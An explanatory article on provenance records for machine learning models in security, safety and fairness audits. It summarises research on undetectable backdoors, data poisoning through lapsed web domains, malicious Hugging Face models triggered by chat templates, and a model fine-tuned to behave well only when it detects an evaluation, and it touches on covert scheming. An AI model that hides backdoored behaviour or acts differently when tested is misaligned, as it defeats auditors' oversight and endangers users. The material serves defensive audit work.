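# Provenance records for machine learning models and datasets in audits of security, safety and fairness

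## What a provenance record contains

A provenance record documents where a machine learning model or dataset came from, who built and handled it, and what each of them did. Art dealers keep similar records for paintings, so that a buyer can check that a work is genuine and that the seller owns it. In machine learning, the object is called an artifact, and it may be a dataset, code, a configuration file or a set of weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. A handler is a person or organisation that creates, changes, stores or passes on an artifact.

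Regulators, security engineers and medical researchers have argued that auditors need a model's history to judge whether it is secure, safe and fair. But that history is usually split among several organisations that do not share their parts, and the people who write the records can often falsify them.

### The W3C model

A widely used vocabulary for provenance records comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV-DM*, the consortium's data model for provenance (Moreau and Missier, 2013), defines provenance as a record of who and what had a part in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. Years before the European Union drafted its AI Act, the standard already stated that people can use this information to assess "quality, reliability or trustworthiness".

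The PROV standard describes every history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a printed book or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions, and may be a person, an organisation or a running program. Named relations record that an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, an activity *was associated with* an agent, or one agent *acted on behalf of* another.

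Because an entity has "fixed aspects", Moreau and Missier treat a car in Boston and the same car after the drive to Cambridge as two entities. By the same logic, a dataset before cleaning and the dataset after it are two entities, with the cleaning as the activity between them. Derivation is the relation between a thing and what it came from. In their example, a painting does not derive from paint that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas. Similarly, if a training program opened a file but skipped every row, the program would have used the file, but the model would not derive from it.

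A PROV record can also include a plan, meaning the steps that an agent intended, so that an auditor can compare them with the steps actually taken. A set of provenance statements, which the standard calls a bundle, is itself an entity with an author and a date. PROV can therefore describe the provenance of the record itself, which an auditor needs to decide whether to believe it.

### A hospital's model as a graph

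Suppose a hospital network collects 100,000 patient records. A contractor cleans them, leaving 92,000. A vendor uses a model hub (a site for sharing models and datasets, such as Hugging Face) to download a base model that another company trained for general use. The vendor fine-tunes the base model (trains it further for a particular task) on the 92,000 records. A clinic then deploys the result.

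```
collection (hospital network)
            |
            v
 100,000 patient records
            |
            |  cleaning (contractor)
            v
 92,000 patient records         base model from a model hub
            |                                |
            +---------------+----------------+
                            |
                            |  fine-tuning (vendor)
                            v
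                     fine-tuned model
                            |
                            |  deployment (clinic)
                            v
                model in use at the clinic
```

The datasets and models are the entities, the steps between them are the activities, and the agents are in parentheses. (PROV draws its arrows the other way, from each result back to its source.) This is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every arrow has a direction and no path returns to its starting point, because nothing can be its own ancestor. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) points out that one can trace such a graph in either direction. An auditor who starts from a strange output at the clinic can work back to the contractor's cleaning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger, and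 a security team that finds one in the base model can work forward to every clinic that runs a descendant of that model. A full graph would also show the datasets and handlers behind the base model itself.

### What each stage adds

The graph shows only the outline. For each step, a full record would give who did it and when, what went in and came out, which code and settings they used, and why.

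*AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the entries for medical data collection in PROV terms and reports a trial of them in ProCAncer-I, a European prostate cancer project with more than 14,300 patient cases. The entries cover who created each patient record and on what date, the name and version of the software, the anonymisation method, and whether anyone later revised or invalidated the record. For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the AI Act (reproduced by Better Regulation) adds the purpose for which personal data were originally collected. The hospital network presumably gathered its records to treat patients, which is a different purpose from training a vendor's model.

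In the example, cleaning removes 8,000 records. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria for including and excluding data, every transformation and every round of labelling, each with a person and a date. Kalokyri and colleagues also log the expertise and years of experience of the people who do the work, since a radiologist's skill at outlining a tumour on a scan affects any model that learns from the outlines. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, uses the term "exclusion provenance" for an account of why observations are absent, which records tend to omit. Without that account, an auditor who sees the drop from 100,000 to 92,000 records can't tell whether the contractor removed duplicates or every patient with an incomplete history.

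Training calls for more technical entries. *Tribuo* (Pocock, 2021) describes a software library from Oracle Labs that writes the record automatically and stores it inside the model. The library separates what the developer fixed before the run, such as the algorithm, its settings and the location of the data file, from facts that arise only during the run, such as a fingerprint of the data that the program loaded. This separation is useful because a file can change while its name and location stay the same. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from Google, would also include the software framework, so that if someone later finds a mistake in its arithmetic, the developer can find every affected model. The paper acknowledges that training in practice often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration file lists, and that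 developers sometimes feed new data or code into a job that is already running.

A record of fine-tuning needs all of this again, plus the exact version of the base model and that model's own provenance. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that someone may have trained the base model maliciously, or tampered with it between its release and the fine-tuning. If the developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, the record should include those ratings too, because they shape the weights. The technical documentation required by the AI Act similarly includes any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the provider used, integrated or modified them, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page.

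Entries for the evaluation stage cover the version under test, the test data, the measures and the results. Annex IV requires dated test reports signed by the person responsible. Kalokyri and colleagues kept only the details of the final model, because storing those of every training run would create too much overhead. As a result, an auditor cannot see how many candidate models the developers tried before one scored well.

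Deployment can change a model too. Engineers often quantize a model before deploying it, converting its weights to less precise numbers so that it runs faster. Chaudhuri and colleagues count the quantized model as a new artifact that needs its own entry. The record would then continue with updates, changes of settings and measurements of how the model performs on the clinic's patients.

The reasons behind decisions are the hardest part of a provenance record to capture. Software can log a timestamp or a setting, but somebody has to write down why the contractor chose one cleaning rule over another. Kalokyri and colleagues' tool has a template where developers record what it cannot extract, such as the model's purpose and ethical concerns. Annex IV requires the rationale and assumptions behind key design choices. Without such entries, an auditor can establish what the contractor did but not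 whether the decision was considered or careless.

### Hashes and signatures

A provenance record is of little use unless the reader knows which file it describes. Two files named "patients_clean" may differ in a thousand rows. Records therefore usually identify a file by its hash, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character string for a file of any size, and changing one digit in one patient record produces a completely different string. If the contractor records the hash of the file of 92,000 records and the vendor computes the same hash when the file arrives, they have the same file.

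A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe how much detail to record as an open question at Google. A record could give only a dataset's address, or it could encode every row cryptographically so that an auditor could check whether a particular patient's record was used in training. Finer detail requires more computation and storage.

A digital signature ties a file or a statement to whoever vouches for it. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software creates the signature from the secret key and the hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. An attestation is a signed statement that a certain step took place on certain artifacts. For example, the contractor might sign the statement "we removed duplicates from the file with this hash, producing the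 file with that hash".

A valid signature shows that the contractor's key was used to sign the statement and that nobody has altered the statement since, but the statement may still be false. Public logs and special hardware can make some falsehoods harder to sustain, but a signature alone does not. The signature on a model also doesn't necessarily identify who made it. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the publisher, who uploads a model to a hub, from the trainer, who ran the job that produced it.

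### Provenance and its neighbours

Several other kinds of document overlap with provenance records, and people often use the names loosely. The closest is lineage, which Pocock treats as a synonym for provenance. Chaudhuri and colleagues use lineage for the transformations that led to a dataset or model, and provenance for a broader record that also covers the infrastructure and cryptographic signatures. The narrower sense of lineage, a record of which artifact came from which, is more useful. In the hospital example, lineage covers the fine-tuned model's derivation from the base model and the 92,000 records, while provenance also includes the contractor's name, the cleaning script and the date.

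A model card summarises what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails, and a datasheet similarly describes a dataset. Developers usually fill them in by hand after the work is over, as Kalokyri and colleagues observe. Both documents describe the finished model or dataset more than the process that produced it. *Workflow Cards* (2026) tried to measure how much they leave out by having a language model answer 33 questions about data, models and the runs that connect them. The model used the cards from five fine-tuning projects and a summary of each run, and other language models scored its answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.611 with all of this material and 0.265 without the run summary. Removing the datasheet-like card barely changed the score.

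Those figures call for caution because no public run summaries existed, so the team had a language model invent run details to fit the real cards, and 13 of the 33 questions were about the run. The experiment supports the claim that ordinary cards have no place for much of what happens during a run, but it cannot show how accurate real run records are. A second test in the same paper used genuine records from a climate-forecasting project. Language models scored about 0.87 when they answered from a readable summary and about 0.45 when they had to query the underlying database through its schema, which suggests that readers can still miss answers in a complete record if they have to dig for them.

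A bill of materials is a list of components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends a version for AI that adds to the general requirements for software, which CISA updated in July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that a bill of materials gives the "what" of an artifact, while signed provenance gives both the "what" and the "how". That distinction has since become less clear. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 guidance extends the bill of materials to systems whose risks also come from model provenance and training data. A bill of materials for the clinic's model would name the base model and the patient dataset, but it might not show that the dataset once had 8,000 more records.

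Developers use experiment-tracking tools such as MLflow to compare training runs. The logs are good raw material for a provenance record because they contain settings, dataset versions and scores, but Vonderhaar and colleagues found that these tools are not built to record details such as preprocessing steps or the choice of variables. Provenance can also be awkward to share because, according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), most machine learning frameworks write it in proprietary formats, although converters such as MLflow2PROV can turn logs into PROV graphs.

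Provenance labels on AI-generated images, video and text are a separate subject, because they describe a model's outputs and not the history of the model itself. They help a viewer find out whether a picture came from a camera or a generator.

### Quality attributes, audits and the auditor's questions

Engineers judge a system by its quality attributes. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines a quality attribute as a measurable or testable property that indicates how well a component meets the needs of the system around it, beyond its basic function. Lewis and colleagues dropped "trustworthiness" from their list because it is a composite of other attributes, and an auditor does better to ask about narrower ones. Security is resistance to deliberate attack. Safety is the avoidance of harm, intended or not. Fairness is the absence of unjustified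 differences in how a system treats people or groups. Practitioners seem to think about these less than about accuracy. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test, accuracy and related properties made up about 19 per cent of the 128 answers and bias about 6 per cent, while fairness came up twice and privacy once.

An audit assesses a system against stated criteria, using evidence, and the auditor has to justify the verdict. In an internal audit the organisation examines itself, as when the vendor's compliance staff review the fine-tuned model before its release. In an external audit the examiner is an outsider, such as a regulator or a firm that the clinic hires. Internal auditors can usually see more, but external auditors have less reason to be lenient. Auditors can be given access to evidence without its being published. *Beyond survivorship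 bias* proposes confidential reviews and secure data environments, so that an authorised party can examine the evidence while trade secrets stay protected.

Checking a process against its record is an old use of provenance. Moreau and Missier give the example of a record the W3C could keep so that auditors can verify that a formal request preceded each draft's publication. The practice is patchier in machine learning, where Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found that existing mechanisms often cover isolated parts of a model's life and rarely connect them.

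Chaudhuri and colleagues offer ten questions that an organisation should be able to answer about any model it uses. Adapted to the hospital example, with some additions about reasons and authorship, an auditor's list might run:

- Which exact base model did the vendor download, who published it, and does the file match the publisher's hash?
- On what data, and by what process, did its makers train it?
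- When and where did the hospital network collect the 100,000 records, from which patients, and for what purpose?
- Which 8,000 records did the contractor remove, under what rule, and who chose the rule?
- Did anyone alter or relabel the records that remained?
- Did the vendor train on the same 92,000 records that the contractor delivered?
- What code, software versions and settings did the vendor use, and how many candidate models did it discard?
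- Which tests did the vendor run, on whose data, and who signed the results?
- Is the model in the clinic the one that passed those tests?
- Who wrote each of these entries, when, and could that person have changed it afterwards?

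## Why testing the finished model cannot replace its history

An auditor who has the clinic's model could skip the questions about contractors and cleaning rules and simply test it. Testing needs less cooperation from the vendor, and it examines the model that patients will actually meet. The argument for asking about the history as well has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An audit must judge properties that matter in situations nobody has tested.
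2. Models that behave alike under test can differ in those properties.
3. Their histories carry information about the difference.
4. Therefore, an audit without the history is weaker than the same audit with it.

The conclusion is only comparative. An auditor could accept it and still regard testing as the most important part of the job.

The first premise follows from what security and safety mean. A secure model resists attacks that nobody has invented yet, and a safe one avoids harming patients whose scans the vendor has never seen. Testers can make only a finite number of queries, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that these cannot guarantee anything about a system unless the auditor adds assumptions.

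Some audits have less to establish. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the auditor compares selection rates by race and sex, normally on data from the tool's past use. If the question is how a tool treated past applicants, the relevant situations are already in the data, so the premise hardly applies. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or that its bias stays within certain bounds, but not that it lacks a hidden objective.

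### How models can pass the same tests and still differ

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that responds to one particular pattern of 40 bits, the length of five characters of plain text. There are 2^40 such patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. An auditor who runs a billion random tests has roughly a 0.09 per cent chance of hitting the right one. For an even chance, the auditor would need about 760 billion tests, which would take 24 years at a thousand tests a second.

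A cleverer search might do much better than this count suggests, because auditors don't choose their tests at random and an attacker may pick a trigger that is easier to guess. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no practical search can succeed.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can alter any loan application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from one that honest training would have produced. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster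 than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

One of the paper's two main results concerns a black-box auditor, who can send inputs to the classifier and see its answers but cannot look inside. The attacker adds a small routine that reads every input as a message followed by a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the routine gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, as with ordinary inputs, the original classifier answers. Without the attacker's signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

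An auditor who read the code might notice a signature-checking routine. The second result therefore concerns a white-box auditor, who sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network of cosine waves:

```
answer(x) = sign( w1·cos(2π(g1·x + b1)) + ... + wm·cos(2π(gm·x + bm)) )
```

Here x is the list of numbers that describes an applicant. The trainer draws the directions g and the shifts b at random and learns only the weights w. A malicious trainer draws the directions from a distribution that looks like the one an honest trainer uses but has a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the secret key to x then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. An auditor would have to solve a problem at least as hard as the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography to tell these directions from an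 honest trainer's. The paper gives a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer.

In these white-box constructions, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who checked the dataset, the code and the settings would find nothing wrong. The theorem therefore supports the second premise, but it also shows that a partial history can fail for the same reason as a test. To rule out this attack, a record would have to cover where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, that the trainer could prove they were drawn honestly, or that several servers could generate them together.

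The theorem does not show that such backdoors are common, or that every backdoor is undetectable. The white-box result also does not cover the usual practice of adjusting all of a network's weights during training. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, have since proved a white-box result for pre-trained image classifiers with several layers, which are closer to what people download from model hubs. Further training by the buyer does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rewrite any network as one that is a layer deeper, computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights.

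### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The paper illustrates the method with a program that adds two numbers, x and y, with the total wrapping round at a fixed limit, and that gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs. The user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Because each question is about random numbers, an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer for one chosen pair. After many repetitions with new values of u, the most frequent answer is almost certainly correct.

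The same idea removes backdoors from some machine learning models, but only under assumptions about the correct answers. The proofs cover cases where those answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or come from a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Where such an assumption holds, an auditor has less need to know who trained the model. Nobody has shown that the correct diagnosis for a scan follows such a formula, and the paper calls its evidence for real-world use preliminary.

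A more recent reply depends on how the backdoor was installed. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, which are training examples altered to make the model misbehave. Kaneko argues that if training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model the attacker's trigger rule, then that training procedure is a way to learn the rule from that many examples. A defender with equally many examples can run it too. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it by this route.

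Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights) were consistent with the argument. When the secret behind the rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and when it was not, both stayed at chance. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and the defender must first obtain labelled examples of inputs that trigger it. The result also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. So an auditor who can establish that an untrusted contractor touched only the labels faces an easier problem than one who doesn't know who had access to the weights. It may be impossible to establish this part of the model's history by examining the model itself.

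Two models can also diverge without any attacker if one of them behaves differently when tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two models produce the same distribution of results under a test, no rule that uses only those results can tell them apart, however differently they behave elsewhere. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the signal was only implicit. One purpose-built model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Behavioural tests can still expose particular failures and set bounds on behaviour under the tested conditions.

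### One score, two meanings

A model's history can reveal differences between models that tests miss. Benchmark contamination is one example. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. If the questions and answers were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models that anyone can download for contamination. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions. Its output included a typing error, "examble", from the original.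 The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question, any answer options and the official answer matched.

They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
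| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The two models in the middle illustrate the second and third premises even better. Their original scores differ by only 0.15 points, but after the correction they differ by 3.5 points and their order is reversed. The correction is deliberately harsh, because a model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them.

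The researchers found all this by testing finished models, without any records, but their method works only when a model reproduces a question almost word for word. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no leaks does not show that the training data were clean.

A developer can instead search the training data for benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a scan of all the training data for overlap with 208 benchmarks. The developers looked for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in a benchmark question. They removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, and logged the file and line of each match. The highest contamination rate in any part of the data was 0.026 per cent of documents. An auditor with access to the data could repeat this search, although a scan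 for identical wording will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

Knowing that a model saw the test questions does not show how much they helped. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this directly with 2,048 new sets of programming tasks in SQL and Python. Each task offered four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that the model could not work out from the question. For each of the two models tested, Singh trained two add-ons per language, one on half of that language's facts and the other on the rest. Every task could therefore be tested on one version of the model that had been trained on its fact and one that had not.

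Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, from a baseline close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Rewording the tasks hardly changed the effect, so an auditor can't count on paraphrased questions to remove it. Singh concludes that provenance cannot show how large the effect is, and that someone has to measure it by experiment. The third premise therefore holds only in a limited form, because the history can show that a score is suspect but not what it should have been.

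The clinic's model could have the same defect. If the vendor measured its accuracy on patients whose records were among the 92,000 used for training, the result would be a poor guide to how it will perform on new patients. An auditor could find the overlap by comparing the two lists of patients, but not from the accuracy figure alone.

### A passed test and a verified origin

A short calculation shows how the history can change what a passed test means. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 5 per cent of models of unknown origin have a certain hidden fault, compared with 0.5 per cent of models whose origin an auditor has verified. Sound models always pass the test. Faulty models pass a weak test 90 per cent of the time and a strong test 1 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model which has passed is nevertheless faulty:

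```
                               P(fault) × P(pass | fault)
P(fault | pass) = -----------------------------------------------------
                  P(fault) × P(pass | fault) + P(sound) × P(pass | sound)
```

For a model of unknown origin and the weak test, this is 0.05 × 0.9 divided by (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1), or about 4.5 per cent. The other cases work the same way:

| Origin | Before testing | After passing the weak test | After passing the strong test |
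|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 5% | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| Verified | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.005% |

Passing the weak test barely changes the auditor's estimate of the probability of a fault, while verifying the model's origin reduces it tenfold. Most tests for hidden backdoors are weak. But in the same table, a model of unknown origin that has passed the strong test is ten times less likely to be faulty than an untested model of verified origin. Auditors should therefore use a strong test where one exists, whatever the record contains.

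In practice nobody knows the starting figures this precisely. Engineers who assess software reliability have the same difficulty. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the usual Bayesian method, in which an assessor forms a view of the failure rate from evidence gathered before testing and then updates it with the test results. If that earlier evidence only partly determines the starting view, the assessor can use the starting view least favourable to the claim that still fits the evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) develops this cautious approach.

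When the earlier evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as the number of successful runs grows, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). The analysis allows for runs that may depend on one another, in which case a thousand successes may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. The paper recommends gathering enough evidence before testing begins, and a provenance record is one place to look for it.

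### Objections

One argument against requiring a model's history is that only its behaviour matters, since what the model does is what harms a patient. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need, at minimum, to be able to query the finished model, because the same data or training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) adds that better tests can distinguish systems with equal scores. For example, testers could look at the size and complexity of a coding agent's edits to see whether it has fixed a bug properly or only patched the case it was given. They could also give a customer-service agent complaints of varying difficulty to see whether it is following a fixed script.

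A model's history matters to an audit mainly as evidence about behaviour that nobody has observed yet. It also helps auditors decide what to test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* gives the example of a model trained on data from an unrepresentative group of people, which suggests particular social biases to look for.

Cen and Alur describe a case where auditors could have found a clue to a problem in the training procedure. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that attracted the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company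 justify the weighting or drop it. They add that auditors can't learn from querying a model what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which also matter in some audits and much of the law.

**Inspecting a model's weights cannot yet replace records of its history.** A good enough inspection might make the records redundant, because whatever training did to a model is in its weights. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers, reading a language model's internal signals, caught 95 to 99 per cent of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. But they judge that the study of models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to establish that a hidden objective is absent. For some networks, the theorem on undetectable backdoors rules out a general method of detecting backdoors unless its cryptographic assumptions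 fail.

Inspection and history also overlap more than the objection implies. Seth and Sankarapu recommend, among other methods, comparing a model before and after a stage of training, which requires someone to have kept the earlier version and to be able to show that it is the right one. Methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights also recover part of its history. Better inspection would still reduce how much auditors depend on records, and for some faults it might remove the need for them.

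A clean history does not guarantee a good model, so good paperwork cannot replace testing. Careful people working with good data can produce a model that fails on an unusual patient, and the verified model in the example above still has a 0.45 per cent chance of a hidden fault after it passes the weak test. The argument for examining a model's history requires only that faults are less common, or easier to find, among models with certain histories. How far that holds depends on the fault, and an auditor needs evidence for it in each case.

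Requiring records of process may lead to box-ticking, with companies producing complete files that nobody reads critically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors of the leading AI companies should see training processes and governance records as well as the models, but warns that such audits could become a "checkbox exercise". It proposes to prevent this partly by leaving auditors free to set their own criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has chosen.

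*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a more critical reading. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind had published one claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers examined it part-time over three months.

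The reviewers found that the safety case relied heavily on behavioural tests and never defined "severe harm". The published material also lacked the engineering records that reviewers in other safety-critical industries would expect, such as those showing how the developer had identified hazards and derived safety requirements from them. The reviewers recommend obtaining those records and comparing the developer's analysis with an independent analysis of how the system could cause harm, so a company can't satisfy the review just by filling in every field.

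### Turning interpretability into checkable questions

Box-ticking is hardest to avoid when the property in question is vague. Vonderhaar and colleagues tried to make one such property, interpretability, easier to check. By interpretability they mean how well people can understand the patterns in the data behind a model's behaviour. A customer can demand an interpretable model, but there is no agreed way to measure whether the developer has delivered one. The researchers therefore broke the demand down into steps. For a model to be interpretable, its development must be traceable, and that requires a provenance record. The record must contain specific items, whose presence anyone can verify.

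The researchers' first experiment used simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to a set of points. The required items were the training data, the test data, the preprocessing steps and the formula of the line. They then followed the record by hand in Microsoft Excel. They deleted empty entries, rescaled the input, calculated the line and obtained the same formula as the original program.

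The second experiment used a model that predicts whether a person's income is high. Nobody could recalculate that model in a spreadsheet, so the record also had to include the chosen input features and a set of counterfactual explanations. These are changes to an input, such as a person's age, education or weekly working hours, that would alter the prediction. The researchers proposed using them to map which kinds of people the model places in each group.

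The first experiment provides stronger support than the second. Someone used its record to reproduce the result, which is good evidence that the record was accurate and complete enough for that purpose. The second experiment showed that the developer had saved the explanations, but the researchers did not test whether these helped anyone understand the model better. The researchers covered only two simple cases, and they acknowledge that their software had no proper place for preprocessing steps and recorded them incorrectly as model parameters.

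The spreadsheet exercise is the better pattern for an audit. In the hospital example, an auditor would check whether the contractor documented the cleaning, and also whether someone else can start from the 100,000 original records, follow the documented rule and get the same 92,000.

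## What the history shows about security

Software engineers were using provenance records against attackers before anyone applied them to models, so security is the area where the practice is most developed. In the hospital example, a record could help the clinic answer three questions about the vendor's model:

- Is this file the one its maker released?
- Could anyone have altered the data, the code or the base model that went into it?
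- If one of those ingredients turns out to be bad, which other models does the fault affect?

With a hash and a signature, the clinic can determine within seconds whether the file is genuine. To rule out altered components, it needs records from everyone who handled them. To find the other affected models, it needs records from companies it has never heard of that built on the same components.

### Impostors on model hubs

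Anyone can open an account on a model hub and upload a file under a name that looks official. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported a Hugging Face repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", which posed as an OpenAI project and contained a trojan (a harmful program disguised as a useful one), according to Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026). A record of the publisher's identity would have exposed it. If OpenAI signs a release, software that checks for OpenAI's signature will reject an imitation.

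Google argued in 2023 that if signing models were normal, a tampered model would either fail the signature check or carry the signature of whoever tampered with it. Its example was PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers altered a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Hugging Face already let developers sign their models at the time, but that few did, probably because looking after the keys is laborious and signing slows down the upload.

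A signature is less useful when the attacker is the genuine publisher. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Two came from an account called Mir2k, which had hidden a program for controlling Windows computers remotely after the weights in the model file. Software that runs models never reads that part of the file, so the program did not run at first. On 26 November 2026 the account changed the chat template, a short script in the same file that formats each prompt. From then on, the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program. Copies downloaded before the change contain the program but not the trigger, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models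 on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

Mir2k could have validly signed every version of these files. A dated hash of each version would have shown that the file changed on 26 November, which is a reason to check what changed. But the hashes would not have exposed the hidden program in the earlier version, because Mir2k never published a clean version to compare it with. To find the program, a user would need to know how Mir2k made the file. Mir2k named the more popular model, which had 1,488 downloads, as a converted copy of a Qwen model. Conversion is mechanical, so if a record listed the source weights and the conversion software, someone else could repeat it and notice that their copy, unlike Mir2k's, had nothing after the weights.

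Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) showed on fifteen models, in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, that an attacker can use templates and configuration files to change what users see while leaving the weights intact. A record that covered only the weights would have missed this attack, so the hashes need to cover those files too.

### Data that change after someone lists them

Attackers can also reach a model through its training data. Researchers had published hundreds of papers on what poisoned data can do to a model, but most assumed that attackers could insert that data into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether attackers could realistically do so.

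Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. A user may therefore get a different image from the one the maintainer saw. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, for example, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. Researchers who studied ten such datasets estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each for no more than $60 a year.

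The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset to find out whether people still downloaded the lists. They returned an error message to every visitor, so they poisoned nobody's data, but in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of the LAION-400M dataset. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none. The one domain that looked suspicious belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

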